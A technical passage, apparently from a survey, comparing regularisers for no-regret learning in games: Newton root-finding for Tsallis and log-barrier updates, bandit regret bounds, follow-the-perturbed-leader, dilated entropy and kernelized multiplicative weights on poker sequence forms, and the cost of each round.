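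Starting Newton's method from the end of the interval takes more passes when there are many actions. With the log barrier and n equal scores, each pass roughly doubles the distance λ − ηs_max until it nears n, so a million actions take about 20 passes. A player in a repeated game can avoid this by starting from the previous round's multiplier, because one round of FTRL moves λ by at most η if payoffs lie between −1 and 1. With η = 0.1 and probabilities like those in the example, the error starts at no more than 0.1 and falls to about 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.00000001 over three passes.

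### Pass counts and timings

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, recommend this warm start and report that Newton's method is precise enough after very few iterations, though they give no count. Adam and Mácha measured related problems, simplex projections with an extra constraint, for between 1,000 and 1,000,000 variables. The number of passes stayed roughly constant, so the time grew almost in proportion to n. For a simplex with an upper bound on each probability, which they solve by sorting, their fitted curve gives about 0.84 seconds for a million variables.

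Ang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Projection onto the Capped Simplex with Applications to Sparse Regression*, used Newton's method to project onto a similar set. Their method ran 6 to 8 times faster than a commercial solver on problems with a million variables or more, but was sometimes slower than existing methods when the vector being projected had entries as large as a million. A player projecting onto the ordinary simplex can avoid such entries by first discarding every action whose entry is more than 1 below the largest.

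Neural-network researchers solve the same equation under the name entmax, which is the Tsallis update with an exponent above 1. At those exponents the slope at zero is finite, so the update can produce exact zeros. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) gives a bisection method for any such exponent and an exact sorting method for 1.5, where the equation becomes quadratic. With partial sorting, the exact method was competitive with softmax on graphics processors. *AdaSplash-2* (2026) uses Halley's method, which is similar to Newton's but also needs the second derivative, for exponents up to 1.5, Newton's method from 1.5 to 2, and the secant method above 2. It switches to bisection whenever a step leaves the search interval. In *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), a tighter starting interval let bisection converge in a few passes. An approximation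 with a fixed number of operations was more than four times faster than this bisection at similar accuracy, partly because bisection spent time checking for convergence.

The largest reported slowdowns come from software that doesn't reduce the update to one equation in one unknown. Kim, Lee and Oh (2025), in *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Decoupled Bandits*, timed Tsallis updates against a rule that only adds random noise and picks a maximum. With a general-purpose conic solver, the Tsallis update was about 130 times slower with two actions and about 1,363 times slower with 64. With warm-started Newton steps, it was still slower than the noise rule, but by a far smaller margin, in tests with up to 254 actions. The warning that other regularisers require solving an optimisation problem every round is therefore accurate, but on a simplex it is misleading unless the programmer uses a general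 solver.

How much a few passes add to the running time depends on what else the player computes each round. A player with 1,000 actions who computes payoffs from a stored 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has to read a million numbers, while ten Newton passes read 10,000. A player who sees only one payoff per round has almost nothing else to compute, so the root-finder can take up most of the time.

### How accurate the solution must be

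Suppose the player stops at a value of λ for which the probabilities sum to 1 + δ, and then divides them by their sum. Before the division, all the errors have the same sign, so their absolute values add up to |δ|. The division changes the probabilities by at most another |δ| in total. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the player loses at most 2|δ| in that round compared with the exact update. Over T rounds,

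extra regret ≤ 2(|δ₁| + … + |δ_T|)

With a tolerance of 1/10,000 in each of 10,000 rounds, the extra regret is at most 2, while the regret bounds are in the hundreds. In the Tsallis example, Newton's method reaches this tolerance on the fourth pass. A looser tolerance of 1/√T still keeps the total regret at order √T.

The bound assumes that the player computes each strategy from the exact total scores, so an error in one round does not affect the next. In mirror descent, an error in λ does carry over if the player stores the probabilities after dividing them by their sum, because the division leaves their distorted ratios unchanged. Storing the slopes θ′(xᵢ) avoids this, because the error shifts them all equally and solving for λ in the next round removes the shift.

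General optimisation theory has a similar condition. Diamandis, Frangella and colleagues (2023), in *GeNIOS*, recall that ADMM, a method that alternates between two subproblems, still converges when it solves them inexactly, provided the errors have a finite sum. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* notes that, on some inputs, bisection needs arbitrarily many passes to reach an exact solution. A learning player does not need an exact solution, and one who uses the Euclidean norm can find it by sorting.

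Near the solution, Newton's method roughly doubles the number of correct digits at each iteration, so high accuracy takes few extra iterations. *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (2025) analyses a game-learning rule in which the single unknown is the step size rather than a multiplier. It proves that Newton's method, started from the last round's value, reaches relative error ε in order log log(1/ε) iterations. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning Dynamics for General Convex Games* (2022) gives a method with a logarithmic regulariser that needs order log log T operations per round on general convex sets, given a routine that solves a simpler regularised problem on the same set.

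The theory is less complete when players see only the payoff of the action they play. Kim and colleagues note that no one has proved how many Newton steps Tsallis-INF needs for its regret guarantee to hold. The algorithm's total running time therefore has no proven bound, although each Newton step takes only order n operations and a few are enough in practice.

### What the extra work buys

Besides eliminating dominated actions in finite time, Euclidean projection shortens later calculations. If the opponent uses only 20 of 1,000 actions, computing a payoff vector requires 20 columns of the matrix, whereas an exact calculation against an MWU player requires all 1,000.

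The Tsallis and log-barrier regularisers are most useful under bandit feedback, where a player sees only the payoff of the action played. The player usually uses that payoff to estimate the whole payoff vector. Here payoffs are written as losses, with the sign reversed, and lie between 0 and 1. If the player chooses action i with probability xᵢ and loses ℓᵢ, the estimate for that action is ℓᵢ/xᵢ, and the estimate for every other action is zero. Dividing by xᵢ makes the estimates correct on average, but the estimate for a rarely played action can be very large when that action is played.

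The curvature of the regulariser determines how much damage these estimates do. A finer version of the mirror descent bound divides the square of each estimate by the curvature θ″(xᵢ). Its expected value in one round is then at most Σᵢ 1/(xᵢθ″(xᵢ)), and regret is at most of order

√(distance × noise × T)

where the distance runs from the uniform strategy to the comparison strategy and the noise is the largest possible value of that sum.

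| Regulariser | Distance, at most | Noise per round, at most | Order of the regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean norm | 1/2 | no limit | none |
| Entropy | log n | n | √(nT log n) |
| Tsallis entropy, β = 1/2 | 2√n | 2√n | √(nT) |
| Log barrier | n log T | 1 | √(nT log T) |

For the log barrier, the distance is measured to a comparison strategy that gives every action a probability of at least 1/(nT), because the distance to a corner of the simplex is infinite. The Euclidean norm gives no bound because it allows probabilities to reach zero. A player who never uses an action cannot learn that it has improved, so Euclidean projection needs some forced exploration in this setting.

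Tsallis entropy balances the two terms, which removes the factor √(log n) from the entropy bound. Orabona presents √(nT) as the optimal order for bandits. The algorithm is called Tsallis-INF, for "implicitly normalised forecaster", after the equation that defines λ. Zimmert and Seldin prove that its regret is at most 4√(nT) + 1 with a step size of 1/√t in the scaling used here. Their general theorem gives entropy a bound of 2√(nT log n) + 1. The Tsallis bound is smaller only when log n exceeds 4, which means at least 55 actions. With 1,000 actions, the leading terms are 4√(nT) for Tsallis entropy and about 5.3√(nT) for entropy, so the worst-case gain is modest in a game of moderate size.

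The gain can be much larger when the opponent's behaviour is steady. If there is a unique best action and each other action i is worse by a fixed average gap Δᵢ, the same algorithm has regret of order Σᵢ (log T)/Δᵢ. It needs no advance information about which situation applies. Zimmert and Seldin report that the best known regret bounds for entropy-based algorithms in this case are weaker, of order (log T)². In their experiments with fixed payoff distributions, Tsallis-INF also performed better than Exp3, the bandit version of MWU.

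The log barrier limits how far a single noisy estimate can move the strategy. Suppose a player with η = 0.1 uses an action whose probability is 0.001 and suffers a loss of 1, so the estimated loss is 1/0.001 = 1,000. Under the log barrier, 1/x rises from 1,000 to about 1,100, and the probability falls only to about 0.0009. Under Tsallis entropy, 1/√x rises from 31.6 to about 131.6, and the probability falls to about 0.00006. Entropy multiplies the probability by e^(−100), so the player is unlikely ever to try the action again.

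Agarwal and colleagues chose the log barrier for this reason. Their algorithm selects among several bandit algorithms, each of which learns only when selected, so it must not stop selecting one that does badly early on by chance but would do well later. They observe that 1/xᵢ grows linearly with total estimated loss under the log barrier, polynomially under Tsallis entropy and exponentially under entropy.

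Other work proves precise bounds on this stability. *Improved Regret in Adversarial MDPs via Model-Free Self-Normalized Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that if the largest loss is B and ηB is at most 1/32, one log-barrier step changes the logarithm of every probability by at most 6ηB. *More Adaptive Algorithms for Adversarial Bandits* (2018) measures distance by the curvature of the barrier and shows that, for step sizes up to 1/81, every probability in a strategy within distance 1 of the current one is between 0.5 and 1.5 times its current value. Such bounds also help prove convergence in games with bandit feedback.

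### Avoiding the equation without entropy

Some rules avoid both entropy and root-finding. The simplest is regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000 and which later became a standard tool for solving poker games. For each action the player keeps the total regret rᵢ, meaning the action's score minus the payoff obtained so far, and plays

xᵢ = max(rᵢ, 0) / Σⱼ max(rⱼ, 0)

or any strategy if no regret is positive. The formula resembles Euclidean projection, which also subtracts a common amount from every score and clips at zero. Projection chooses that amount so that the results sum to 1. Regret matching uses the payoff obtained so far and then divides by the sum, so the player has no multiplier to find and no step size to choose. If a player starts with equal probabilities and the three actions earn 1, 0.5 and 0, the payoff obtained is 0.5, the regrets are 0.5, 0 and −0.5,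 and the next strategy puts probability 1 on the first action.

The theorem that only entropy allows normalisation by division covers regularised updates on the simplex that depend on the scores alone. Regret matching falls outside the theorem because it also uses the payoff obtained, which depends on the player's own past strategies.

The regret bound for regret matching has a short proof. Let r⁺ be the vector of positive regrets and g the vector of regrets from the latest round, so gᵢ = uᵢ − ⟨u, x⟩. Because x is proportional to r⁺, the inner product ⟨g, r⁺⟩ is zero, and the squared length of r⁺ grows by at most the squared length of g. With payoffs between −1 and 1, that increase is at most 4n per round, so after T rounds no regret exceeds 2√(nT). When players see all their payoffs, the bound for MWU grows with √(log n) instead of √n, so the regret matching bound is much weaker for large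 n.

Gemp (2024), in *Nash Equilibria via Stochastic Eigendecomposition*, describes a way to remove the multiplier by tuning the regulariser itself. Here the regulariser is part of the payoffs. If g now stands for the payoffs of the player's actions, all between 0 and 1, the player maximises

Σᵢ gᵢxᵢ − (γ/(1 + 1/p)) Σᵢ xᵢ^(1 + 1/p)

The penalty is a Tsallis regulariser with exponent 1 + 1/p, up to a constant and a scale. The condition for a maximum is gᵢ − γxᵢ^(1/p) = λ. If γ equals (Σᵢ gᵢ^p)^(1/p), the solution has λ = 0, and the best response is

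xᵢ = gᵢ^p / Σⱼ gⱼ^p

With p = 2 and payoffs of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the probabilities are 0.794, 0.198 and 0.008. The disadvantage is that γ depends on the payoffs and therefore on the opponents' strategies. Adding a constant to every payoff also changes the strategy, which does not happen with a fixed regulariser. Gemp then fixes γ at n, an upper limit on its tuned value. This turns the equilibrium conditions into polynomial equations, but the strategy no longer has a closed form. At an exact solution, no player can gain more than (n log n)/p by deviating in the original game. With ten actions, guaranteeing a gain of at most 0.1 requires p of about 230.

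Follow the perturbed leader replaces the solver with randomness. In each round the player adds fresh noise to every score and plays the action with the highest total:

play the action i that maximises sᵢ + zᵢ/η, where zᵢ is random

The player makes n random draws and takes one maximum. The noise smooths the choice as a regulariser would, since an action that is slightly behind is still chosen some of the time. With Gumbel noise, the probability of choosing each action is exactly the MWU formula. Kim and colleagues explain that Fréchet-type noise, which produces large values more often, corresponds to Tsallis entropy. Exponent β corresponds to a shape parameter of 1/(1 − β), so β = 1/2 gives shape 2. Chen and Honda (2025) note in *Note on Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader in Combinatorial Semi-Bandit Problems* that such noise gives optimal regret in standard bandit problems, both against an adversary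 and with fixed payoff distributions.

Drawing an action this way does not give the player its probability, which bandit estimates divide by. Geometric resampling estimates the reciprocal of that probability. After playing action i, the player redraws the noise until action i wins again. Each redraw succeeds with probability xᵢ, so this takes 1/xᵢ redraws on average, and the player uses the count in place of 1/xᵢ. Rare actions take more redraws, but the player chooses them less often, so the average over all actions is n redraws of n numbers each, or n² operations per round. *Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness* (2015) cites the result that stopping after M redraws adds at most nT/(eM) to the regret. Setting M to √(nT) therefore keeps the total regret at order √(nT).

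A refinement greatly reduces the computation needed for resampling. Action i can be selected only if its noise is at least as large as that of every action with an equal or better score. If i ranks k-th by score, this happens with probability 1/k. *Nearly Linear-Time Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Weakly Observable Graph Bandits* (2026) describes how to generate only draws that meet this condition by swapping the largest noise value among those k actions into position i. Each draw is then k times as likely to select i, so the average number of redraws falls from n to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is close to log n. With 1,000 actions, this reduces the work from a million operations per round to about 7,500.

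Kim and colleagues eliminate resampling in a setting where the learner plays one action and observes another. They replace the unknown probabilities with an approximation that depends only on scores and ranks, and keep the same order of regret as the Tsallis algorithm. In their experiments, this rule had lower regret than the Tsallis and entropy versions. Perturbation is less convenient when a player needs the mixed strategy itself, for instance to compute a duality gap, because the player has to estimate the probabilities from repeated draws. A regularised update returns them all at once.

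## The case for fitting the regulariser to a structured strategy set

On the simplex, an update without a formula requires solving only one equation in one unknown, because the probabilities satisfy a single equality. Many games have strategy sets with dozens or millions of equalities, each with its own multiplier. On such sets the entropy update has no formula, and searching for one number no longer solves the subproblem. The third view of regularisers starts from the fact that a regulariser fitted to the constraints can split the subproblem into small pieces that are easy to solve.

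### A minimum probability for every action

Even a small change to the simplex, such as requiring every action to keep a probability of at least γ, prevents normalisation by division. *Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026) imposes this floor on a player who sees only the payoff of the chosen action while the payoffs drift over time. The floor keeps the player exploring. It also ensures that the KL divergence from any strategy to the current one is at most log(1/γ), and the regret proof relies on this bound when the best action keeps changing.

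With entropy, the player applies the usual multiplicative step, which gives probabilities w, and then moves to the closest strategy that respects the floor:

xᵢ = max(γ, c·wᵢ), where c makes the probabilities sum to 1

With w = (0.85, 0.105, 0.045) and a floor of γ = 0.1, raising the third probability to 0.1 and dividing by the new sum gives (0.806, 0.0995, 0.095), which leaves two actions below the floor. Fixing the third at 0.1 and scaling the others to share the remaining 0.9 pushes the second down to 0.099, so it must also be set to 0.1, and the answer is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The player has to work out which actions sit at the floor, much as Euclidean projection requires working out which actions keep positive probability.

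The projection takes little computation. Robinson and Herbster's *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) gives an exact method that takes time proportional to n, even when each action has a different floor. A player can also avoid the projection by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into w, which guarantees a floor through a direct formula and has the same regret bound. Robinson and Herbster prefer the projection when changing the weights costs money, as in a share portfolio with transaction fees.

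### Items, routes and poker hands

In many games a pure strategy, meaning a complete plan without randomisation, combines smaller choices. A list of zeros and ones can describe it, with a 1 for each choice the plan includes.

If a player must pick m of d items, each plan is a vector of zeros and ones with exactly m ones. The player's mixed strategies reduce to vectors of d inclusion probabilities that sum to m. With d = 100 and m = 10, there are about 17 trillion plans but only 100 probabilities.

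In a routing game, the player picks a path through a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links without loops. The strategy vector has one entry per link, the probability that the player uses that link. At every node between the start and the destination, the probability flowing in must equal the probability flowing out. A chain of 20 stages with two parallel links at each stage has 40 links but 1,048,576 paths.

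Games played over several moves also have this structure, and Kuhn poker is the standard small example. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player checks or raises by one chip. After a raise, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player either checks, which ends the betting, or raises, and then the first player folds or calls. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

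The first player may have to decide twice with each of the three cards, so there are six decision points. Only three plans per card differ in practice: raise, check then fold, and check then call. This gives 3³ = 27 pure strategies. A 13-card deck would give 3¹³ = 1,594,323.

The sequence form describes a mixed strategy much more compactly. It has one entry for each action at each decision point, equal to the product of the player's own probabilities on the way to that action. With a queen, the first player's entries satisfy

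x[raise] + x[check] = 1

x[fold] + x[call] = x[check]

A player who checks with probability 0.8 and then calls half the time has x[raise] = 0.2, x[check] = 0.8, x[fold] = 0.4 and x[call] = 0.4. There are 12 entries for the three cards, plus a constant 1 for the start of the game. Each entry is a product of the player's own action probabilities, which makes the expected payoff linear in each player's vector. The payoff can therefore still be written xᵀAy, and the regret and duality gap arguments for matrix games still apply.

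### Plain entropy without its formula

Suppose a player picks two items out of four, and the exponentials of η times the scores are 6, 2, 1 and 1. On a simplex, the player would divide each exponential by their sum. Here the inclusion probabilities must sum to 2, and scaling the exponentials to that total would give the first item a probability of 1.2. The update with plain entropy, Σ xᵢ log xᵢ, therefore caps the first item at 1 and scales the others to sum to the remaining 1, which gives (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25). To compute this update, the player again has to find out which probabilities to cap.

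The sequence form is harder. Let w be the exponential of η times an action's score. With a queen, the two equalities have multipliers λ and μ, and the conditions for a maximum are

x[raise] = w[raise]·e^(−1−λ)

x[check] = w[check]·e^(−1−λ+μ)

x[fold] = w[fold]·e^(−1−μ), and likewise for call

The multiplier μ raises the probability of checking and lowers those of folding and calling, so it is not a common factor of the entries. Eliminating μ leaves a quadratic equation in e^(−λ/2), which can still be solved by a formula. A third decision after the second would raise the degree to four, and a fourth decision would raise it to eight, for which no general formula exists.

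The Euclidean norm does no better. *Block-Coordinate Methods and Restarting for Solving Extensive-Form Games* (Chakrabarti, Diakonikolas and Kroer, 2023) reports that projecting onto a sequence form with n entries takes on the order of n log² n operations. That is nearly linear, but game solvers have seldom used this projection.

### Dilated regularisers

Hoda and colleagues proposed building the regulariser out of local ones. At each decision point j, let p_j be the player's last action before reaching j, and let b_j be the local strategy, meaning the entries x[ja] for the actions a at j, divided by x[p_j]. A dilated regulariser is

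R(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ · x[p_j] · φⱼ(b_j)

where φⱼ is an ordinary regulariser on the local simplex and αⱼ is a positive weight. The factor x[p_j] is the probability that the player's own choices allow j to be reached. It scales the penalty in the same way as the payoffs that depend on j, so the best local strategy at j does not depend on how often the player gets there.

The player can therefore work backwards from the last decisions. With all weights equal to 1, define the value of decision point j as

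Vⱼ = max over local strategies b of { Σₐ bₐ(η·s[ja] + Σ Vⱼ′) − φⱼ(b) }

where the inner sum covers the decision points j′ that can come next after action a. By the time the player reaches j, those values are known numbers, and what remains is a subproblem on a simplex. If φⱼ is negative entropy, the solution is the familiar formula:

Vⱼ = log Σₐ exp(η·s[ja] + Σ Vⱼ′)

Each local probability is its own exponential divided by that sum. Suppose η times the scores for a queen are as follows:

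| Decision | Action | η × score | Value of later decisions | Exponential of the total | Local probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a check and a raise | Fold | −0.4 | 0 | 0.670 | 0.332 |
| After a check and a raise | Call | 0.3 | 0 | 1.350 | 0.668 |
| At the start | Raise | 0.3 | 0 | 1.350 | 0.377 |
| At the start | Check | 0.1 | 0.703 | 2.233 | 0.623 |

The 0.703 is the logarithm of 0.670 + 1.350. A second pass, from the start of the game to its end, multiplies the local probabilities and gives x[raise] = 0.377, x[check] = 0.623, x[fold] = 0.207 and x[call] = 0.416. The two passes take time proportional to the number of entries. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that only dilated regularisers are known to allow linear time on the sequence form.

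Mirror descent uses the same recursion, with each local penalty replaced by a divergence from the current local strategy. The local regulariser need not be entropy. With a Euclidean or Tsallis φⱼ, the player solves one equation in one unknown at every decision point, so the disagreement about root-finding on the simplex also applies to these smaller problems. Determining which choice reaches equilibrium sooner requires measurement.

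The weights αⱼ were a problem for a long time. To prove that dilated entropy had enough curvature, researchers gave each decision point a weight that grew with the size of the game below it. A larger weight makes the player's strategy at that decision change less with each update, so learning was slow at the start of the game, where one choice affects everything after it.

### MWU over every pure strategy

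Another approach ignores the structure and treats each pure strategy as a single action. The player can then run MWU on an ordinary simplex, with its usual update formula and a regret bound of order √(T log N) for N pure strategies. But N can be in the trillions, and the player cannot store that many probabilities.

Farina, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games*, showed how to run this algorithm exactly without listing the pure strategies. The method relies on every plan being a list of zeros and ones. The score of a plan is then the sum of the scores of its components, and its weight is a product:

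weight of plan v = exp(η Σ_{k in v} s_k) = Π_{k in v} b_k, where b_k = exp(η·s_k)

The player stores only the d numbers b_k. The kernel adds up the products over all plans:

K(b, y) = Σᵥ Π_{k in v} b_k·y_k

If every entry of y is 1, the kernel is the total weight of all plans. If the entry for component h is 0 and the rest are 1, every plan that uses h drops out, and the kernel is the weight of the plans that avoid h. The probability that the player uses h is therefore

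x_h = 1 − K(b, all ones except a zero at h) / K(b, all ones)

One evaluation for the denominator and one for each component make d + 1 in total.

When the player makes d independent yes-or-no choices, the plans are the corners of a hypercube, and the kernel factorises into (1 + b₁)(1 + b₂)…(1 + b_d), where b_k is the weight on "yes" for choice k. Computing this product takes about d operations, even though there are 2^d plans. The player says yes to choice k with probability b_k/(1 + b_k).

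For sets of m items, the kernel is the coefficient of zᵐ in the polynomial (1 + b₁z)(1 + b₂z)…(1 + b_d z). In the example with exponentials 6, 2, 1 and 1 and m = 2, the six pairs have weights 12, 6, 6, 2, 2 and 1, which sum to 29:

| Item | b | Weight of pairs without it | Probability under MWU over pairs | Probability under plain entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 24/29 = 0.828 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 13 | 16/29 = 0.552 | 0.5 |
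| 3 | 1 | 20 | 9/29 = 0.310 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 20 | 9/29 = 0.310 | 0.25 |

The last two columns differ because the plain entropy regulariser penalises the inclusion probabilities, while MWU over pairs uses the entropy of the distribution over pairs and so always gives every pair positive probability.

The player can multiply the polynomial out one item at a time and discard powers above m. Farina and colleagues also store the partial products from each end of the list. To leave out an item, they combine the product of the items before it with the product of those after it. Computing all the probabilities takes on the order of dm operations, or about 1,000 for picking 10 items out of 100, which has 17 trillion possible selections.

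Some sets have no efficient kernel. If a plan assigns d workers to d jobs, for example, the kernel is the permanent of a matrix, which researchers believe no fast exact algorithm can compute. Mirror descent with plain entropy on the inclusion probabilities still works there, but it requires a projection every round. Perturbation is another option, since it only requires finding the best plan for noisy scores. When a plan picks m of d items, this takes about d log d operations per round, though Farina and colleagues note that its regret bounds are often worse.

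### What the kernel gains in regret

On the sequence form, the kernel follows the game tree. The partial kernel at decision point j is

Kⱼ = Σₐ b[ja] · Π Kⱼ′

where the product covers the decision points that can come next. Evaluating the full kernel separately for each entry would take quadratic time, but Farina and colleagues reuse the partial kernels and bring the whole update down to linear time.

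They compare their regret bound with those of earlier linear-time methods. Let A be the largest number of actions at any decision point, D the depth of the player's decision tree, and L the largest possible sum of the entries of a sequence-form strategy. For the first player in Kuhn poker, L is 7. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the usual method in poker programs, runs a separate learner at each decision point.

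| Method | Order of the regret bound |
|---|---|
| CFR with regret matching | L√(AT) |
| CFR with MWU | L√(T log A) |
| Dilated entropy, with growing weights | 2^(D/2) L√(T log A) |
| Dilatable global entropy, a later variant | L√(T log A) |
| Kernelized MWU | √(LT log A) |

The last line holds because a player has at most A^L pure strategies, and the logarithm of that number is L log A. The regret bound is smaller than the best earlier one by a factor of √L, so the number of rounds that guarantees a given duality gap falls by a factor of L, which can be very large in a real card game.

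Because the simulation is exact, other theorems about MWU on matrix games also carry over. If all players use an optimistic version, which uses the last payoff vector as a forecast of the next, each player's regret grows only as log⁴ T. For the earlier linear-time methods in the comparison, regret grew as T^(1/4) at best.

The experimental evidence is less clear. Farina and colleagues ran the optimistic version in three- and four-player Kuhn and Leduc poker, and its regret levelled off while CFR's kept growing. But with the largest step size, play diverged in three-player Leduc. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe the method's numerical performance as somewhat disappointing and consider the method more important in theory than in practice.

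### The two methods coincide

Substituting Kⱼ = exp(Vⱼ) turns the equation for the partial kernel Kⱼ into the equation for the value Vⱼ in the dilated recursion. In the queen example, the exponentials at the first decision sum to 3.583. The three plans have total scores of 0.3, −0.3 and 0.4, which give weights of 1.350, 0.741 and 1.492, and these also sum to 3.583. Dividing each weight by the sum gives 0.377, 0.207 and 0.416, the same probabilities as before. A player who uses dilated entropy with every weight αⱼ equal to 1 is therefore running MWU over all the pure strategies.

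Bai and colleagues proved this equivalence for mirror descent in 2022, but the standard analysis of mirror descent did not yield the low regret bound, so the only proof of it used the kernel. Fan, Kroer and Farina (2024), in *On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy and Lower Bounds for Online Learning*, made the standard analysis work by changing the norm used to measure distance. In the usual ℓ1 norm, a sequence-form strategy can have length L, because the entries for all three cards count although the player holds only one. Their norm sums over the player's own actions but takes only the largest branch wherever chance or the opponent decides what comes next, so every strategy has length 1.

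In this norm, dilated entropy with equal weights has curvature of at least 1, and the divergence from the starting strategy is at most log N, where N is the number of pure strategies. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the standard bound becomes

regret ≤ √(2T log N)

For the first player in Kuhn poker, log 27 is about 3.3, so the bound is about 2.6√T. In a game with a single decision, the bound reduces to the earlier one for MWU on a simplex.

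The same paper proves a lower bound for any algorithm and concludes that no regulariser can improve on this one by more than logarithmic factors. The gap shrinks to a constant factor if all decision points have the same number of actions and each action that does not end the game can lead to at least two further decision points. Kuhn poker fails the second condition, because a check with a given card leads to only one later decision. A direct proof is also easier to reuse than the equivalence. Fan and colleagues apply their direct proof to a mirror descent version of Clairvoyant MWU and obtain the fastest known rate of convergence to coarse correlated equilibria in these games.

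Fan, Maiti and colleagues (2025), in *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings*, extend the equivalence from trees to directed acyclic graphs, where different routes can meet again at the same node. Here dilated entropy is

R(x) = Σ x[e] log(x[e]/x[v])

with one term for each link e, where v is the node at which e begins. They show that R(x) is minus the entropy of the path a player draws by walking from node to node and choosing each link with probability x[e]/x[v]. No other way of drawing paths with the same link probabilities has higher entropy, since remembering how one arrived at a node can only make the next link more predictable. The best trade-off between score and entropy over all distributions on paths is therefore also the best one over link probabilities. The paper proves that the two algorithms produce identical strategies in every round.

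### Is entropy over pure strategies the best choice?

For many structured sets, then, the fitted regulariser is entropy after all, applied to whole plans instead of their components. Fan and colleagues ask whether this choice is always the best, assuming that every plan's payoff lies between −1 and 1 in each round. They prove that on any set of N plans with d components, every algorithm can suffer regret of order

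√(T log N / log d)

MWU guarantees a regret bound of √(T log N), so it is worse than the best algorithm by at most a factor of order √(log d). With a million components, √(log d) is about 3.7.

The proof uses the Sauer–Shelah lemma, which implies that any large family of plans contains a group of about log N / log d components on which every pattern of zeros and ones occurs. If an opponent varies only those components' payoffs, the player faces a hypercube of independent choices, where regret must grow as the square root of the product of T and the number of choices.

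MWU's regret has the best possible order when a player makes several separate choices at once, picking one action in each. The same is true for paths in the worst case, because for given numbers of links and paths there is a graph on which every algorithm has regret of at least order √(T log N). Particular sets of plans can allow lower regret.

Sets of m items are easier when m lies between log d and √d. Here MWU has regret of order √(Tm log(d/m)) whatever its step size. If the same m items earn the most in every round, a small step size finds them too slowly. If one item leads for a while and its payoff then alternates, a large step size overreacts. A mixed regulariser does better:

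R(x) = Σ xᵢ² + (1/m) Σ xᵢ log xᵢ

Its regret is of order √(T(m + log(d/m))), which no algorithm can improve on. The quadratic part of the regulariser penalises large changes in any one inclusion probability, and the entropy part penalises many small changes spread over the items. Each part compensates for a weakness of the other, and the starting strategy is only about m + log(d/m) away from any plan, compared with roughly m log(d/m) under MWU.

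The advantage appears only in very large problems, at least in the proven bounds. With d = 10,000 and m = 100, the mixed regulariser's bound of √(18T(m + log(d/m))) is about 43√T, while MWU's bound of √(2T log N) is about 33√T. The mixed bound can be smaller only when d is more than about 3,000 times m. The mixed regulariser's update also has no closed form. The regulariser's slope contains both xᵢ and log xᵢ, so the player must solve numerically for each item as well as for the multiplier.

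### Computing the best regulariser

One could compute the best regulariser for each strategy set instead of designing it by hand. Gatmiry, Schneider and Jegelka (2024), in *Computing Optimal Regularizers for Online Linear Optimization*, prove that for any pair of strategy set and payoff set that meets a symmetry condition, FTRL with some regulariser has regret within a constant factor of the best possible algorithm's. The constant is the same in every dimension.

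They also give an algorithm that finds such a regulariser. It lays a fine grid over the strategy set, represents the regulariser as the maximum of many nearly quadratic pieces centred on the grid points, and solves a convex program for the pieces' heights, slopes and curvatures. This computation does not depend on T and is done once, before play begins. Each later update takes about d² operations, up to logarithmic factors.

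The preparation takes roughly exp(d² log d) time in dimension d. Ignoring constants, that is 10^100 operations for ten dimensions, so the method is practical only for very small d. A faster general method may not exist, since Gatmiry and colleagues show that even checking whether a given regulariser has a required amount of curvature is NP-hard.

Their symmetry condition requires a set to contain −x whenever it contains x. Neither the simplex nor the sequence form satisfies this, and extending the result to such sets is an open problem. Fan and colleagues conjectured in 2025 that negative entropy, in a suitable space with additional variables, is a general recipe for plans made of zeros and ones. They have confirmed this for paths in directed acyclic graphs.

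## Does a cheaper step mean a shorter run?

The cases for the different regularisers have counted the work in one update and the growth of regret separately. A player who wants an approximate equilibrium pays for both together:

total time = number of rounds × (cost of evaluating payoffs + cost of solving the subproblem)

Entropy's formula reduces only the time spent solving the subproblem. How much this shortens a run depends on how long the subproblem takes compared with evaluating the payoffs, and a regulariser that needs more rounds can easily lose the time it saves in each one.

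### The cost of one round

In a dense 1,000 × 1,000 game, sorting for a Euclidean projection takes some 10,000 comparisons, about as little work as Newton's method, while computing the payoffs takes a million multiplications. Removing the subproblem entirely would therefore shorten the run by only about 1%. Switching to entropy saves less than that, because the player still computes 1,000 exponentials, and an exponential takes a processor much longer than a comparison. Gao, Kroer and Goldfarb (2019), in *Increasing iterate averaging for solving saddle-point problems*, measure their poker runs in payoff evaluations instead of seconds because they assume that the subproblem takes much less time than a payoff evaluation, whichever regulariser the player uses.

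In larger dense games the subproblem matters even less, since the payoffs take n² operations and the sort only about n log n. It matters when payoffs are cheap:

- A player who samples one action of the opponent reads a single column of the matrix, or 1,000 numbers, so the sort takes ten times as many operations as the payoffs.
- With a million actions and only ten non-zero payoffs per row, the payoffs take ten million multiplications and the sort about 20 million comparisons.
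- Kuhn poker has six possible deals and five ways for the betting to end, so its sequence-form matrix has only 30 non-zero entries, while the first player updates 12 entries every round.

If solving the subproblem takes half of each round, replacing it with a formula that takes no time would at most halve the run. A regulariser that still requires solving the subproblem but needs only a third as many rounds would finish sooner.

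### Rounds needed in theory

Suppose the entries of the 1,000 × 1,000 matrix are random, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the players want a duality gap of 0.01. The √(2T log n) regret bound for MWU guarantees this after about 550,000 rounds. Optimistic updates have a much better guarantee. Optimistic MWU (OMWU) counts the latest payoff vector twice, the second time as a forecast of the next one:

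xₜ₊₁,ᵢ ∝ exp(η(sᵢ + uₜ,ᵢ))

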